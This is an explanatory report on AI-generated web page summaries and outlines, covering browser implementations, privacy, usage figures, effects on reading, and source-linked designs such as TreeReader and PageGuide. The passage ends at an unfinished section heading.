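# Reading the Web Through AI Summaries and Outlines: Benefits, Reliability and Costs

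## How page summaries and outlines are made, and who uses them

A page summary is a short text about a single web page. A language model, a program that writes by predicting one piece of text after another, produces the summary when a reader with the page open presses a button. An outline is a set of headings that shows how a text is organized, often with the full text underneath. The source is the page, article or document being summarized or outlined.

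Summary buttons reached the main browsers within a few years. Fast Company Middle East's *AI is taking over your web browser* described early examples, including a "Generate page summary" button in Microsoft Edge and a pop-up in the smaller browser Arc that summarised a link to help the reader decide whether to click. Apple added a button to Safari in iOS 18.1, which 9to5Mac (2024) tried out that July. Mozilla added summaries to Firefox on iPhones in September 2025. A month later, Google reduced the process to one tap in Chrome for Android, as Android Authority's *Gemini webpage summaries are now just one tap away in Chrome* (2025) reported.

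Some users say that AI summaries save time and make hard texts easier to understand. Others say that they misreport sources and weaken understanding, and a third group wants summaries that lead the reader back to the source. Much of this disagreement depends on how a page is turned into a summary.

### From the page to the summary

In Firefox on an iPhone, readers can ask for a summary of a page by shaking the phone. Mozilla's engineering post *Under the hood* explains that the browser grabs the page's content, passes it to a language model and returns the result.

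Much of a web page is menus, advertisements, buttons and links to other stories, which makes the main content harder to extract. Firefox summarises only pages that support Reader View, the mode that strips a page down to its article. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, had to build a similar step to compare Google's search summaries with the pages they cite. Their software isolates the main body of each article, removes headers, footers and navigation menus, and turns the rest into plain text.

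Plain text loses a page's layout, so a table can come out as a run of cells without the columns that showed what each number meant. Readers' comments usually sit outside the part that the software takes for the article, so a summary may leave out even a long and useful discussion. Paywalls can hide much more, and a summary of the visible fragment can still read like a summary of the whole article. Mozilla explains in its help page, *Use Firefox to summarize webpages*, that the feature can summarise only the text visible in the browser. Xu and colleagues met the same limit on 262 pages, where they could keep little more than the headline and the opening paragraphs.

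Some browsers pass on a different selection. Microsoft's assistant Copilot can work from page content or screenshots, according to the company's *How Context Clues work in Copilot in Edge*. *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, a blog post by the consultancy DEJAN, describes how Chrome takes the page as it appears on the screen, flags paywalled text, and removes advertisements and anything embedded from other websites, which on many sites would include comment threads and interactive charts. Google warns users that its assistant Gemini might use page content they can't see. A page can also contain text intended to influence the summariser.

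The extracted text then goes to the model with an instruction, which the reader often doesn't see. When PiunikaWeb (2026) tried Firefox for Android's summaries on one of its own articles, the browser sorted the summary under labels such as what happened and why it matters. That format suits a news story better than a recipe or a philosophical essay. Other tools let the reader write the instruction. Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*, a guide to an optional Firefox window with a built-in assistant, suggests asking for a two-sentence summary of the page or a list of every person it mentions.

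Finally, the model writes the summary. Older summarising programs often copied sentences from the source, and a copied sentence can mislead only by being taken out of context. A language model composes new sentences, so it can condense three paragraphs into a line and replace jargon with everyday words, but it can also make claims that aren't on the page. Mozilla tells users that the technology is predictive and that they should check summaries against the original page.

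### When the page is too long

Longer pages are harder to summarise. Before choosing a model, Mozilla had five candidates summarise the same web pages and used another model, GPT-4o, to score each summary on coherence, consistency with the source, relevance (whether it concentrates on the most important content) and fluency. Mozilla then averaged the four scores. The top three models were about equal on texts of up to roughly 2,000 tokens (the word-pieces in which models process text), which Mozilla says is about the length of the average web page. Beyond 5,000 tokens, the models' scores diverged and quality dropped. The average does not show which of the four qualities suffered, and a summary of a long page could well be fluent but less accurate.

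Partly for this reason, Firefox won't summarize long pages. The limit is 5,000 tokens according to the engineering post, and 5,000 words according to the help page, or 3,000 words when the summary is generated on the phone. These limits differ, since 5,000 tokens of English is somewhat under 4,000 words, but a long report or a book chapter exceeds all of them.

A tool that accepts such texts has to manage their length. The crudest method is to cut the text off at a fixed point. This does little harm to a news story, which puts its main facts first, but more to a research paper, which tends to discuss its limitations near the end. Another method is to search the text for the passages that best match the reader's request and give the model only those.

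A third method is to summarise the text in pieces and then summarise the summaries. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reading tool for academic papers that works this way, because language models tend to overlook details in long inputs. The model first summarises each paragraph. It then summarises each section using only the summaries of its paragraphs and subsections, and the whole paper using only the section summaries. A paper with six sections of five paragraphs each would have 30 paragraph summaries, six section summaries and one overall summary. This keeps each input short, but the model writes the overall summary without seeing the original text. If a paragraph summary omits a qualification, later summaries cannot restore it, and a mistake in a paragraph summary can be repeated in the overall summary.

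### Four kinds of tool

Page summaries and outlines both start from one known page. 9to5Mac found both in Safari's Reader mode, which had a new Summarize button next to a table of contents for pages with headings and subheadings. A table of contents that repeats the page's own headings contains no model-written text that could be wrong. TreeReader's outline is more informative but riskier, because it puts a model-written summary under each heading, with the original text one level below.

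A search-result summary is an AI-written answer that appears above the search results and draws on several pages. The best-known example is Google's AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight references per overview, and 32 in one case. Google's software chooses the cited pages, and the reader has usually opened none of them. Errors can therefore come from choosing the pages, combining pages that disagree, or rewriting what they say. One overview in the study gave 2024 as the year of the film *Good Grief*, while its cited pages were split between 2023 and 2024.

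A chatbot answer is a reply to a question asked of an assistant such as ChatGPT, and it may or may not be based on a page the reader has seen. The difference can be hard to spot even within one browser. In Firefox's Smart Window, the assistant automatically uses the page on the screen, so it answers a question about "this article" from the article itself. The sidebar chatbots in an ordinary Firefox window cannot access the open tabs, so they can answer from the article only if the reader supplies the text.

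These differences limit how far a finding about one kind of tool applies to another. An error rate for AI Overviews includes search failures, which can't occur when a tool summarizes a single open page. An experiment in which people read a summary instead of the text is weak evidence about an outline that keeps the text on the screen.

### Terms for judging a summary

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary. Mozilla warns that a summary may repeat inaccuracies from the page, so a faithful summary can still be wrong.

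An unsupported claim is a statement in the summary that the source does not back, whether or not the statement is true. One AI Overview in the study by Xu and colleagues stated that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on the ticket site AXS. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, though the tickets may well have been sold there. Another overview contradicted its source by describing the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon. The cited text explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

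An omission is something important in the source that the summary lacks. Xu and colleagues use the label "Omitted" differently, for claims like the AXS one that the cited pages don't address. In this report, those are unsupported claims. A reader can test a doubtful claim by searching the source for it, but can't find an omission this way because the summary contains nothing to search for.

Comprehension is what a reader can answer about a text immediately after reading it, and retention is what they can still recall hours or days later. A reader may do well on questions straight after reading a summary but remember little of it the following week, so a study that tests people only at the end of a session measures comprehension but not retention.

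### Where the page text goes

All four big browsers now offer page summaries, but they differ in where the model runs. Apple's Safari guide covers the button, and a separate Apple privacy statement from September 2026 covers the processing.

| Browser | What the reader uses | Where the page text goes | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Gemini, in a panel beside the page | To Google | Google |
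| Edge | Copilot | To Copilot | Microsoft |
| Safari | Summarize button in Reader | Stays on the device, or goes to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers | Apple |
| Firefox on iPhone | Shake, icon or menu | Stays on an iPhone 15 Pro or later with iOS 26 or later; otherwise goes to Mozilla's servers | Mozilla |
| Firefox on Android | Shake or menu | To Mozilla's cloud | PiunikaWeb |
| Firefox on desktop | Smart Window (early beta) | To Mozilla's servers, then to the model's provider | Mozilla |

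A company that receives the text of a public news story learns mainly what the reader is reading. The text of a page behind a login can also reveal private information. DEJAN gives the example of a bank balance, which Gemini can process if the user asks about that tab.

Google's rules are the most complicated. Gemini in Chrome requires the user to sign in and opt in, and it is not available in Incognito mode. Opening the panel shares the current tab by default, and the user can add up to ten more, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in October, Google temporarily logs page content to the user's account but does not show it in the activity record. If the "Keep activity" setting is on, Google stores chats about the page for 18 months unless the user changes the period, and human reviewers read some of them. Google keeps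 the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. If the setting is off, it keeps chats for 72 hours, though it may keep submitted feedback for up to three years.

Microsoft does not save the browsing data in the conversation history, but it does save Copilot's response, so a summary of a private page stays in the history. Users can switch off Copilot's access in Edge's settings. If an organisation has set no policy of its own, Microsoft leaves that access on by default outside the European Union and off inside it.

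Apple and Mozilla promise to keep less data. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute does not retain the data it processes or make it accessible to Apple. Apple does not specify whether Safari summaries run on the device or on those servers, but users can find out by going to Privacy & Security and turning on a log of the requests that leave the device. With Smart Window, Mozilla forwards requests under its own name so that the model's provider cannot tell which user sent them, and it says that neither Mozilla nor the provider stores the chats. Only on-device processing frees readers from relying on a promise about what happens on a server, and in Firefox it comes with the shorter limit on page length.

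### How many people use these tools

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the 2026 edition of its yearly *Digital News Report*. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use ranged from 5% in the oldest age group to 17% in the youngest.

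Of these users, 34% had a chatbot summarise news, or three or four in every hundred respondents. Asking follow-up questions was more common, at 42%, while 35% asked for the latest news, 33% asked the chatbot to assess how reliable a source was, and 30% wanted news in a form that was easier to understand. Summarising was the most common use in Canada and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom had the lowest use of chatbots for news, at 4%, against 14% in South Korea, according to the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). The podcast's host, Mitali Mukherjee, cautioned that the figures cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini but not AI answers in search.

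Search-result summaries reach far more people, because they appear without anyone asking for them. Google said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than 2 billion users. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending American queries, each from a browser with no history. An overview appeared for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Queries that began with "how" produced an overview 84.3% of the time, and those that began with "who" did so 47.9% of the time. Overviews were also more common for health queries (26.6%) than for political ones (7.5%).

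The overall figure depends heavily on which topics were trending. Sport made up just over half of the queries and produced an overview only 9.8% of the time. Without sport, the rate rises to about 18%. Everyday searches are a different mix from trending ones, so the rate for questions is probably a better guide to how often someone looking for an explanation will see an overview.

Browser makers' help pages give no usage figures for their summary buttons. Zhang and colleagues interviewed six graduate researchers while designing TreeReader, and five of them used language models to summarise papers. They found the summaries useful mainly for papers outside their own field, and too wordy for topics they already knew.

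## What users say they gain and what they say they lose

Supporters of summaries mostly cite a lack of time. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, readers often ask for a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary of a linked article. In *What's wrong with asking for a TL;DR?*, the user RivieraKid defended these requests after other users voted them down. RivieraKid estimated that a summary often provides 90% of an article's value for a tenth of the time and, more importantly, a tenth of the effort. A summary can also show whether an article with an unclear title is worth reading.

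The 90% is a guess, and a reader who stops at the summary can't check it. Time pressure is a common reason to rely on summaries, though. In *The New Calculator?* (2025), an interview study, 16 of 26 students used generative AI to summarise information, and one said they did so when "crunched for time". In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at a liberal arts college said that summarising dense readings helped them manage heavy course loads.

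Supporters add that readers have always used aids like these. One of them, commenting on Marc Watkins's essay *No One is Talking About AI's Impact on Reading*, wrote that books have long had indexes and abstracts, and that readers also rely on reviews and study guides. The commenter argued that people know a good deal about works they have never opened, and that much of it is basically correct. In the commenter's view, deep reading is valuable only up to a point, and it takes time from other things.

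Even a rough gist may be enough for triage, which means using a summary to decide whether to read a source, or which parts of it. But a summary can lead readers to skip a useful source, as Eaton (2026) points out in *AI-Generated Reading Summaries Are Enough*, a chapter whose title states the view Eaton rejects. Eaton's first-year writing students look for articles on two concepts, genre and transfer, and may discard an article that discusses both at length if the summary doesn't stress those words. Readers probably never learn that they skipped a good article, though they soon notice when a misleading summary leads them to open a poor one.

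### Texts that readers would otherwise give up on

In spring 2023, Watkins had first-year students read a difficult essay by the media critic Neil Postman with one of two AI reading assistants, Explainpaper or SciSpace. Both tools let students upload a text, then highlight a confusing passage to get a plainer version or ask questions about the whole text. Watkins's *Automated Aid or Offloading Close Reading?* collects what the students wrote afterwards.

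Most users were enthusiastic. One said their generation finds the words in older papers hard, and that "the AI puts the text into a 'language' or 'words' we use". A student with learning disabilities found that shortening the reading to a paragraph they could understand helped them see the main claims of each section. Another user stopped to ask about words they would normally have skipped. Several felt calmer, and some believed they remembered more than usual.

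Watkins reports students' reflections but no test scores, so the claims about memory are impressions. Some of his questions also invited a favourable answer, such as whether the app had reduced the stress and anxiety of difficult reading. The reports of relief are more convincing, because students are the best judges of whether a text felt less daunting.

For readers with dyslexia, length alone can be a barrier. One software engineer in *An Empirical Investigation of the Experiences of Dyslexic Software Engineers* (2025) describes facing 30 pages of reading just to find out what to do, and fears documentation more than any other part of the job. Ayo, a student who learned at 27 that she was dyslexic, gives one of several first-hand accounts in *Dyslexia Voice* (2025), a Dyslexia Scotland magazine issue about AI. She used to reread the same paragraph repeatedly. When she could no longer follow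 one heavy reading, she had AI break it into sections and write prompts so that she could test her understanding step by step. She kept working with the text, so her method is closer to an outline than to a summary.

Pat, another contributor, uses AI to summarise long or complex information because she has trouble keeping things in her working memory. She warns readers to treat it as "scaffolding - not a crutch", since relying on it too much could make them lose literacy skills and ideas of their own. A self-published author in the same issue asked ChatGPT to proofread her story and found that it had dropped some parts and condensed others.

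In *Beyond Simplification*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 adults with dyslexia-related reading difficulties. These readers understood the concepts but needed more time to decode dense text. They found over-simplified versions patronising and valued AI help only when they could check it. The team then ran a small pilot in which dyslexic adults answered questions on two excerpts, with 20 readings of each version of each excerpt.

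With the original text, readers answered 66% of the questions correctly on one excerpt and 72% on the other, and they rated the effort at 6.4 out of 7. A commercial simplifier for dyslexic readers cut the time by about two-thirds and the effort to 1.5, but correct answers fell to 62% and 58%. The drop from 66% to 62% could be chance, but the drop from 72% to 58% probably isn't. Readers were still far more willing to use the simplified version, so their preference was a poor guide to how much information it kept.

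Better spacing, with the wording unchanged, raised correct answers to 84% on both excerpts and cut the time by about a tenth. With the team's own system, which protects key terms and instructions while rearranging the rest, correct answers reached 96% and 94% in under 60% of the original time. This is early evidence, since the system's designers ran the test and used only two excerpts, but it suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the layout, which a tool can improve without deleting anything.

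Readers with dyslexia also differ from one another. IT Brief New Zealand reports that researchers at Swinburne University in Australia found no single feature that helped every participant, although summaries were among the features people found useful. Three of these researchers also worked on *DysLexLens* (Rezazadegan, Kia and colleagues, 2026), which describes dyslexic learners' experiences with AI tools as "largely underexamined". *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (2026) reports that summaries of about 2,000 news articles met a readability target, but the team did not test them on dyslexic readers.

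*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Live Better with ADHD*, from the American ADHD organisation CHADD, recommends AI for summarising complex information. The learners with ADHD in *It's Like Drinking from a Fire Hose* (2026), a study of educational videos, were more cautious. Five of them worried that a summary might miss what the teacher wanted them to learn. One asked, "is that actually what I'm supposed to be pulling out of it?" Checking a summary against the video takes sustained attention, which these learners find hard, so the people who would benefit most from a summary may also be the least able to verify it.

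The evidence on second-language readers is thinner. *Reading.help* (2025) describes a tool that gives readers of English as a foreign language a short summary of each paragraph but leaves them to interpret the English themselves. Its designers avoided full translation because it can tempt learners to translate whole passages and lose interest in new vocabulary. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports a trial in which plain-language rewriting helped most on the questions that readers of the original found hardest, but 93% of the participants were native speakers. The review *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a study of students with visual and hearing impairments who used ChatGPT to summarise texts. The study also raised concerns about over-reliance.

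### Detail, voice and the work of reading

Watkins was worried after his pilot. He accepted that the assistants helped students with learning disabilities, but many other students seemed to think the benefit was not having to read a hard article. In his later essay, he argues that engaging with an author's ideas can make readers question deeply held beliefs, and that a made-to-order summary doesn't do this.

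He is also a fiction writer, and he found that an assistant could give a plausible account of what happens in a James Joyce story but failed completely when asked about the craft. Newer models may well do better at such analysis, but a reader who wants to experience a story's rhythm gets little from a description of it.

Howard, a blogger, extends the point to nonfiction. In his experience, most books are meant to change how readers think about a subject, so picking out their "key messages" is highly subjective. Readers can decide whether to trust a human summariser's judgement, but that is harder with an AI system because they can't see its reasons.

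Eaton and his students found an example when they compared AI summaries with an article on authority in discourse communities, which are groups that share ways of communicating. The summaries correctly stated that the community grants authority, can take it away and continually renegotiates it. They did not explain that authority also depends on being able to speak, be heard and use the community's ways of talking, so a student could learn everything in the summaries and still misapply the concept.

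How much a reader loses to a summary depends on the page. Sarris observes in *Resist Summary* that most of what people read, including the news and much popular nonfiction, is already summary, and takes this as a reason to read less of such writing. The observation also weakens the case against summarising routine news, because an article that condenses a press release has less voice and reasoning to lose than a short story.

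When the makers of HN Companion presented their tool on Hacker News in February 2026, the main issue was preserving the commenters' voices. The tool sorts the comments in a long thread into three or four topics and shows a selection of them, with links to the originals. The programmer Simon Willison described a similar attempt in *Summarizing Hacker News discussion themes with Claude and LLM* (2023). In *Show HN* (2026), georgeck, one of the makers, compared the tool to sorting the files on a cluttered desktop and agreed that a tool that altered the files would be no use.

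A user called altmanaltman said that reading one line at a time had never felt overwhelming, and that the threads were there "for pleasure and engagement". The summary made everything seem "robot-written with no personality". A more accurate summary would not resolve this objection, because altmanaltman wanted to read the comments themselves.

One user, rayshan, said that top threads now often passed 1,000 comments and that the summaries saved "a ton of time". Another of the makers, annjose, pointed out that comments on one topic are often scattered across a thread, so a reader going from top to bottom may not connect them. HayBale, who saw little use for most AI summaries, thought this one could help people judge whether a discussion was interesting, but wanted it much shorter, with a one-line heading for each topic. georgeck conceded that summaries weren't for everyone but said the tool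 had a steady daily audience.

Some objections have little to do with AI. Hacker News moderator dang asked a user to stop posting generated summaries and said that human-written ones weren't welcome either, because summaries are too generic to start an interesting conversation and users should look at the articles. In *Artificial intelligence and the efficiency trap*, Serazio (2024), a professor of communication, compares trading quality for efficiency to teaching 1,000 students at once, which would be possible but worse for everyone than a class of 30.

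Anne-Laure Le Cunff, a researcher at King's College London who once worked at Google, thinks readers lose something when an answer comes quickly. In The Straits Times' *Why AI summaries pose a danger to learning* (2026), she describes an experiment in which people waiting for the answer to a question that intrigued them remembered unrelated information from the wait far better than they otherwise would have. When an AI tool answers in three seconds, she argues, "the window closes before curiosity can deepen", and the reader misses the nearby article or the tangent they might have followed.

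The experiment shows that curiosity helps memory, but not that people who browse for longer are curious while they do it, and some are surely annoyed. Le Cunff is also writing about search, where an answer can stop people from visiting a page at all. Someone who summarises an open page can still read it, and a good summary may give them a new question to pursue.

Critics also value summarising a text oneself, because deciding what matters requires a reader to connect its parts and relate them to what they already know. For this reason Eaton wants students to read first, then generate a summary and compare it with their own understanding. Used this way, a summary makes reading take longer, which few people who press a summary button want. It is also doubtful how many of those who plan to read the source later actually do.

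### Eight weeks of reading with a chatbot

Fu, Wester and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regulated Reading with AI Support*, followed 15 undergraduates through an elective course on AI at a large American public university. Students had two required readings a week, typically 5 to 20 pages long. They could hand in either a written reflection or a log of a reading session with a chatbot, and the whole class chose the log. Each log had to contain at least three prompts, and students received credit for submitting it, however shallow the conversation.

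Over eight weeks, the students recorded 239 sessions and 838 prompts. The researchers could classify 822 of the prompts by the kind of thinking involved.

| Kind of prompt | What the student asks for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | A summary, an explanation, or where the text mentions something | 59.6% |
| Reasoning | Implications, comparisons or applications | 29.8% |
| Metacognition | A check on the student's own understanding, or on the text's credibility | 8.5% |
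| Decoding | The meaning of a word or phrase | 2.1% |

Requests for summaries alone made up 30.3% of all prompts. In each session, the first prompt was about comprehension 90.3% of the time, but by the third, reasoning prompts were the most common kind, at 49.4%. The third prompt was the last in 72% of sessions. Fu and colleagues conclude that students left just as they reached the harder questions, and that they treated the required minimum number of prompts as a maximum.

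Their own figures leave room for doubt, because longer conversations were not necessarily deeper. In the sessions that continued, reasoning fell back from the fourth prompt onwards to 30.2% and comprehension rose to 56.9%, often because students asked for a final list of takeaways. The 72% also reflects homework as much as AI, since most students given a minimum and no reward for exceeding it will probably do the minimum.

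The students knew better ways to prompt the chatbot than the ones they usually used. Their instructor taught them to write detailed prompts in the first week, and in interviews and written reflections they said that good questions and follow-ups brought better answers. Yet only 4.3% of their prompts went beyond a basic request, and seven of the 15 students never used the techniques they had been taught. The chatbot suggested a specific follow-up 50 times, and students took it up 10 times. These habits barely changed over the eight weeks, but they varied widely between students. Comprehension accounted for 24% of one student's prompts and 86% of another's.

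Students also used summaries to decide what to focus on. One had the AI break an article into nine main points, decided that points four to six mattered most and asked ChatGPT for more detail on those. Fu and colleagues call this reading "through AI rather than with it", and warn that students may feel they have covered a text when they have seen only the parts they asked about. The logs recorded students' prompts but not how much of each article they read, so it is unclear how common this was.

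One student said AI made reading more efficient but did not improve comprehension. Another learned what an article was about, but "not enough to form my own opinion about it", and went back to read parts of it. Two found that skimming the text first led to better questions, which fits Eaton's advice.

These findings come from 15 students on one course, only five of whom gave interviews. One of the researchers taught the course, so students may have described their habits too favourably. The team excluded three other students for minimal engagement, so the class as a whole probably put in less effort than the figures suggest. The researchers did not test comprehension, and no comparison group did the same readings without AI. The study is good evidence of how students behave when a chatbot is available and the stakes are low, but it can't show whether using the chatbot made them understand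 less.

### A full reading, a skim or no reading at all

One of the five interviewees, P12, described both gains and losses. P12 has dyslexia and found that ChatGPT broke down difficult material and gave examples of definitions. For classes that mattered less, P12 put all the reading into AI and would "barely try to understand it". After two years of relying on AI for reading, P12 felt less able to analyse things.

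The tool was much the same each time, but what P12 would have done without it varied. Supporters and critics tend to make different assumptions about that alternative. Supporters picture someone who would otherwise have read nothing, such as a student about to abandon Postman's essay or a reader facing 1,000 comments. That person gains from even a modest gist, provided it is accurate. Critics picture someone who would otherwise have read the whole text, and who therefore saves only time while losing the detail, the voice and the practice in working out what matters.

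Many readers would otherwise have skimmed, and a summary compares better with skimming than with full reading. A skimmer sees the author's own words and can stop at anything surprising, including details a summary would leave out. But skimming often covers a text unevenly. Eaton cites research from 2013, long before ChatGPT, which found that students often took their source material from the first two pages of a reading. A decent summary of the whole article could have served some of them better.

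Readers can't always tell whether they would have read the full text without a summary, partly because having a summary available changes how they behave. P12 procrastinated more knowing that AI could summarise a reading in seconds, and then had time only for the summary. A reader who says the night before a deadline that they wouldn't have read the text anyway may be right, but only because they had the summary to fall back on.

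Watkins settled on a rule that his students should use AI only when they would otherwise have stopped reading or skipped ahead. The rule relies on their honesty about when that is. It also suggests a limit of experiments that give one group the full text and another a summary. These test the critics' comparison of summaries with full reading. To test the supporters' comparison with partial reading, they would need a third group who receive the full text and may stop whenever they like.

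## The case for summaries and outlines that lead back to the source

A third group of users and designers thinks summaries do most of their harm by replacing the source. A reader who stops at the summary can't notice its errors and misses the detail and voice that critics value. This group wants summaries to direct readers to the relevant parts of the source, as HN Companion does when it links its selected comments to the original thread.

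Readers would still get a quick overview, and they could check it without searching the whole page. But the designs differ in how much of the source they show, which affects the faults a reader can find. A reader can find an unsupported claim by following a link from a sentence to a passage, but finding an omission requires something that covers the whole source, such as an outline or a map.

### Outlines that open into the text

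TreeReader summarises a paper's paragraphs and then builds section summaries from them. A column on the left shows the paper's structure. In the middle, each paragraph or subsection appears as a card with a few key points. One arrow opens a section to show its cards, and another goes back up a level. A panel on the right shows figures, as well as the original text of a selected paragraph.

TreeReader generates the source references in the same step as the summaries. The model receives one paragraph at a time, along with the paper's abstract. It must return two to five key points, with no more than 70 words in total, and copy the original text that supports each one. TreeReader shows that text when the reader hovers over the end of the key point.

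The references that Zhang and colleagues designed are probably weaker higher up the outline, where the model works from summaries and likely copies its evidence from them. The reader has to go down to the paragraph to reach the original words. Even there, the model chooses the quotation and could pick a real sentence that only partly supports the point, though a reader who compares the two can at least see the mismatch.

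All six researchers in the design interviews complained about sifting through a paper to find what was new. Many also said that abstracts and conclusions often missed the contribution. An outline lets such readers skip the familiar sections and still see that they exist.

Five other researchers tried TreeReader and an ordinary PDF reader on two review papers, with five minutes to skim each paper and up to 25 minutes to answer eight detailed questions. On average, they felt they had understood more after skimming with TreeReader. Deeper reading gave mixed results, and some participants had trouble finding specific details. The test didn't allow keyword search, which people often use to find things in a PDF. Ratings from five people can suggest that the design is promising but can't show whether it improves comprehension.

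### Evidence highlighted on the page

Outlines suit long texts with clear sections, but many web pages are shorter and messier, and a reader may want to check only one statement. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) describe a browser extension for these cases in *PageGuide*. They criticize current assistants for giving answers without showing where on the page the information came from.

The PageGuide extension numbers the visible elements of a page, such as paragraphs, buttons and images, and records the text and position of each. The model receives this list and the reader's question. After every factual claim in its answer, it must give the number of the supporting element and an exact phrase from it. The extension turns each reference into a link that scrolls the page to the evidence and highlights it. If the evidence is in a map or a chart, the model can draw boxes and arrows on a screenshot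 instead. PageGuide answers questions and guides users through tasks, but the same kind of link could follow each sentence of a page summary.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PageGuide with 92 students in a laboratory. Each student had up to three minutes to check each of eight answers. They checked half of the answers with PageGuide's highlights and references, and the other half using the same tool with these switched off. Across the study, half of the answers were wrong.

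| Answers that students checked | Accuracy without highlights | Accuracy with highlights | Time without highlights | Time with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 77% | 73 s | 67 s |
| About a single page | 53% | 62% | 77 s | 75 s |
| From tasks across several pages | 76% | 88% | 80 s | 74 s |
| Right answers | 71% | 86% | 82 s | 71 s |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 70% | 76 s | 77 s |

The times are inconsistent, because an overall average can't be lower than the averages of both its parts. The saving is only about four to six seconds whichever figures are right. The gain in accuracy matters more, and it appeared for both right and wrong answers.

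Students did worst on the single-page tasks, which are the closest match to checking a page summary. Guessing whether each answer was right would have scored about 50%, so 62% is not impressive. The researchers deliberately chose dense pages, such as transit timetables and maps, and an ordinary article would probably be easier to check. Still, even with highlights, students misjudged 30% of the wrong answers.

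Unreliable highlights may be part of the reason. On the single-page tasks, 70% of the evidence identified by the model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched what human annotators had marked, and it found 60% of what they had marked. A newer model might do better. Students also searched less for themselves when they had highlights, selecting text 1.2 times per single-page task instead of 4.2. That saves work if the highlight is in the right place, but it makes a misplaced one more harmful.

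Most students liked PageGuide's highlights. For single-page answers, 89% agreed that the tool made the final answer easier to verify, though only 67% said they would prefer to use it in future.

### Maps of many sources

Search-result summaries draw on several documents, so a correct link shows the reader only a small part of the material. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied AI Overviews) tested whether the on-screen arrangement of 60 documents helps people check a summary of them.

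Their system splits each summary sentence into separate claims and searches the documents for sentences with similar meaning or wording. A language model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence, and the reader can open the passages behind the label. In the team's example, a summary sentence says Hurricane Harvey intensified over unusually warm water and made landfall as a Category 5 storm. The system marks the first claim as supported and the second as contradicted, because a source describes a Category 4 storm. With a single link for the whole sentence, the reader might have been led only to the passage about warm water and missed the mistake.

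Eighteen people used the system with three arrangements of the documents, all with the same labels and links. The first was a plain list. The second was based on the summary, with the most relevant documents closest to it and the documents ordered from top to bottom by the sentences they matched. The third was a topic map that placed similar documents near one another and marked where the evidence for each summary sentence came from.

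Over ten tasks, participants averaged a score of 6.33 with the list and 8.61 with each of the other two arrangements. They took 12.25 minutes with the list, 8.24 with the summary-based layout and 10.68 with the topic map, which was not clearly faster than the list.

More than half of the improvement came from two tasks, naming the topics in the documents and estimating how many documents discussed a given topic. Both can help a reader find omissions. In another of the team's examples, all the sentences in a summary of 60 business and science articles clustered around global infrastructure on the topic map. A separate group of 26 articles, about dark matter and experimental jet engines, had no summary sentence near it. A reader who followed every link in that summary could have found each claim supported without learning that most of the science was missing.

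The layout made little difference when participants looked for contradicted or unsupported claims, probably because the labels already pointed to them. Every version had the same labels and links, so the study can't show how much those helped. One reason for caution is that the summary-based layout made participants more confident but no more accurate when they had to pick out the documents behind a sentence's label.

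### Notes beside the text

*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) describes a tool modeled on writing in the margin. The reader selects a passage, and an AI-written note appears beside it. The document stays on the screen, and clicking the note highlights the passage it belongs to.

Joshi and Vogel ran three online experiments. Participants read non-fiction texts of about 500 words and either made three notes on each or received three replies from a chatbot. Two hours later, they had 60 seconds per text to answer six multiple-choice questions from memory. Joshi and Vogel call this a comprehension test, though after two hours it also measures retention.

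The first experiment compared margin notes with a chatbot in a side panel. Of the 26 participants, 17 ranked the notes first. Several liked not having to move to a separate chat, and with the notes they could select a passage and ask about "this". Test scores did not differ between the two.

In the second, 30 people either chose which passages to summarise or let the AI place three summary notes for them. The AI tended to put its notes near the beginning of the text, while people spread theirs more evenly. Choosing the passages took 39 seconds longer and felt like more effort, but 23 people ranked it first. One said it meant they had to "actually read the document". Again, the scores did not differ.

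The third experiment tested the value of effort more directly. Its 32 participants used six techniques, one for each text:

- receiving an AI summary of the selected passage;
- filling in one or two blanks in an AI summary;
- writing a question for the AI to answer;
- answering a question from the AI;
- writing a note and revising it until the AI approved it;
- writing a note with no AI help.

On a scale of 0 to 100, the median effort rating was 10 for receiving a summary and 62.5 for writing a note alone. But the median score was 4 out of 6 for receiving a summary and 5 for every other technique, a difference just short of statistical significance at the usual .05 level (p = .054).

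Writing a note alone was about three times as mentally demanding as filling in the blanks, but the median score was the same. This counts against the argument that readers learn more from summarising a text themselves because it is harder. Joshi and Vogel were surprised and ran further experiments to check whether their method had caused the result. One set left a 24-hour gap before the test, and another used graduate-level texts with scores out of 12. They still found no significant differences.

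Effort probably helps only when it goes into understanding the text. Typing a note, or rewording it until a model accepts it, also takes effort, and some of that effort takes attention away from reading. All the participants had the full text and chose their own passages, so most of the benefit may have come from reading it, whichever technique they used. If so, the results support keeping the source on the screen but are little evidence about people who read only a summary.

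The experiments don't rule out a benefit from effort. A test with 32 people and six questions per text can easily miss a modest benefit, and the lowest median score came from the least demanding technique. Joshi and Vogel also cite two earlier studies in which note-taking with more human involvement improved comprehension.

### Definitions that the author approves

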